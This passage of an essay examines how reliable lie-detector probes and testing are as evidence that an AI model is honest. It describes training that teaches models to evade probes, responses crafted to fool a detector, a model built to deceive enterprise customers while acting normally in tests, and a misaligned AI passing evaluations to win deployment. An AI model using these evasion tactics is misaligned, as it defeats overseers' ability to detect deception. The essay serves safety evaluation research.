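Two claims can carry very different risks even if they have the same credence and equally rare exceptions. The number of primes up to x overtakes li(x) near 10<sup>316</sup>, but this harms nobody who computes with small numbers, because their work doesn't push them towards 10<sup>316</sup> and the primes don't change in response to what people check. Work with neural networks may push people towards the exceptions, and the networks may change in response to what people check.

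Training can turn a rare exception into a common one. Suppose a probe misses one lie in 10,000, and developers penalize a model for every lie the probe catches. If each round of training doubles the odds of an undetected lie relative to a detected one, then after 14 rounds about 62% of the remaining lies are undetected. The original miss rate was correct, but only for the mix of lies the model told before training. The model may instead learn to stop lying, and *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) is named after these two outcomes.

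Attackers can also search for exceptions. The same paper describes how to write, by hand, a sensible response that misleads its lie detector. One such response barely changes the detector's average accuracy, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

A deceptive model could find exceptions too, by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that steers enterprise customers who ask about renting computing hardware towards one provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. When the prompt mentioned an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, but it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal when the prompt mentioned a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in a sense, the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that setting. An auditor who posed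 only as a free user would still have missed behaviour that affects enterprise customers.

### Sampling nature and sampling a model

Because of this kind of risk, the Alignment Research Center is willing to use samples to learn about nature's data, but not about a model that training has optimized to look good. A good model would do well on the cases developers look at, but so would a model that is good only where developers look. Good results on those cases therefore give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two, however many cases there are.

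The center's researchers apply the same rule to the parts of a model. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but deception could arise from interactions among many neurons, so they want to divide the computation into pieces that are simple and unable to "conspire". When the inputs come from the world, they would combine the two approaches. For example, if the inputs followed a bell curve with an unknown mean, they would estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output from its weights.

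The 3/n rule still holds despite this argument. If the test inputs are a fair sample of what the finished model will receive in use, and the model can't detect that it is being tested, 3,000 clean results still put the failure rate below about 0.1%, however training changed the parameters. But tests often differ from real use in ways a model could detect. And even within that limit, a system that handles a million conversations a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

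Defenders of testing can point to its long record in engineering. As Franklin describes, researchers who simulate ocean turbulence can't prove how their programs will behave, so they run them with many settings and generalize from the results. Researchers can test a fraud-detection algorithm by planting known patterns in artificial data and checking whether it finds them. Neural networks are also too complicated for proof. Gradual deployment adds a safeguard, because engineers can find and fix faults while the consequences are still small. Recent history gives this some support. Hollinsworth and colleagues list incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked organizations and tried to mislead people, and people discovered these incidents while they could still respond.

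Christiano, who runs the center, gives this side considerable weight. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates only a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, though he adds that developers could apply workable methods badly.

One objection to testing in stages is that it relies on faults showing up early. Unlike a weak bridge, a misaligned AI might perform better because it is being inspected. Christiano describes an AI whose goal is to be deployed as widely as possible, so it does whatever makes it look aligned in every evaluation. We would expect a model that was waiting for a later stage to pass all the earlier ones. This is a strong reason not to treat a clean record as proof that a very capable model is safe. The objection is weaker for today's systems, whose failures are often easy to see, and it gives no reason to skip a test that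 might reveal a problem.

### Observations that would change the credence most

An experiment is most informative if it would probably fail when the claim is false. Researchers can make such a failure more likely by registering their prediction, which means publishing the claim, the method and the criterion for success before collecting the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI research venues require registration, which they currently don't.

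Registering a test in advance helps because it prevents researchers from choosing which result to report. Suppose a probe that works has an 80% chance of passing a test and a useless one has a 5% chance. A pass on a registered test then has a likelihood ratio of 16. If researchers instead try 20 variants and report the best, at least one is almost certain to pass if the method works, but at least one also has a 64% chance of passing if the method is useless, assuming the variants are independent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6.

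Testing probes allows many such choices. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs and three follow-up questions. They used different questions for their two sets of agent tasks because the vaguer question gave too many false alarms on the longer tasks. The choice of question changed a probe's score by as much as 0.33 in their smallest model, but by 0.06 or less in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. They report the alternatives, so readers can take this into account, but readers wouldn't need to if the test had been registered.

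*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones do, because researchers can easily keep trying until something works. This answers an economist's objection that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Registration still allows exploration, as long as researchers label it.

Researchers can also design tests for the cases where failure is most likely. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many lie detectors were tracking whether the model had followed its instructions, so they asked questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the ninth avoided this only because it tended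 to give reversed scores. One of those eight had been trained on nearly 130,000 responses and had scored 0.901 in the role-play test, but scored 0.032 here.

Suppose that a reliable probe has a 90% chance of passing a new test of this kind and an unreliable one has a 5% chance. If we treat the probe's reliability as equivalent to the claim, a pass would raise the credence from 0.72 to 0.98, and a failure would lower it to 0.21. Testing the probe on another thousand lies of a familiar kind would barely change the credence.

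Such a test loses most of its value as evidence once designers train for it. von Klinski and colleagues' probe scored a perfect 1.000 on all three of their tests for misleading cues. They say this is unsurprising because they built its training data to separate truth from those cues. Passing all three is also not enough, since an earlier probe was nearly perfect on each of them in the model Gemma 4 but scored 0.171 in the role-play test. Someone other than the designers should therefore choose the cues, after the probe is final.

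None of this tests what happens when training rewards a model for evading the probe. Cooney and colleagues suggest contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch them. If a skilled team with full access to the probe and plenty of time could not produce a model that evades it, that would be the best evidence yet for relying on the probe, at least against opponents no better than that team.
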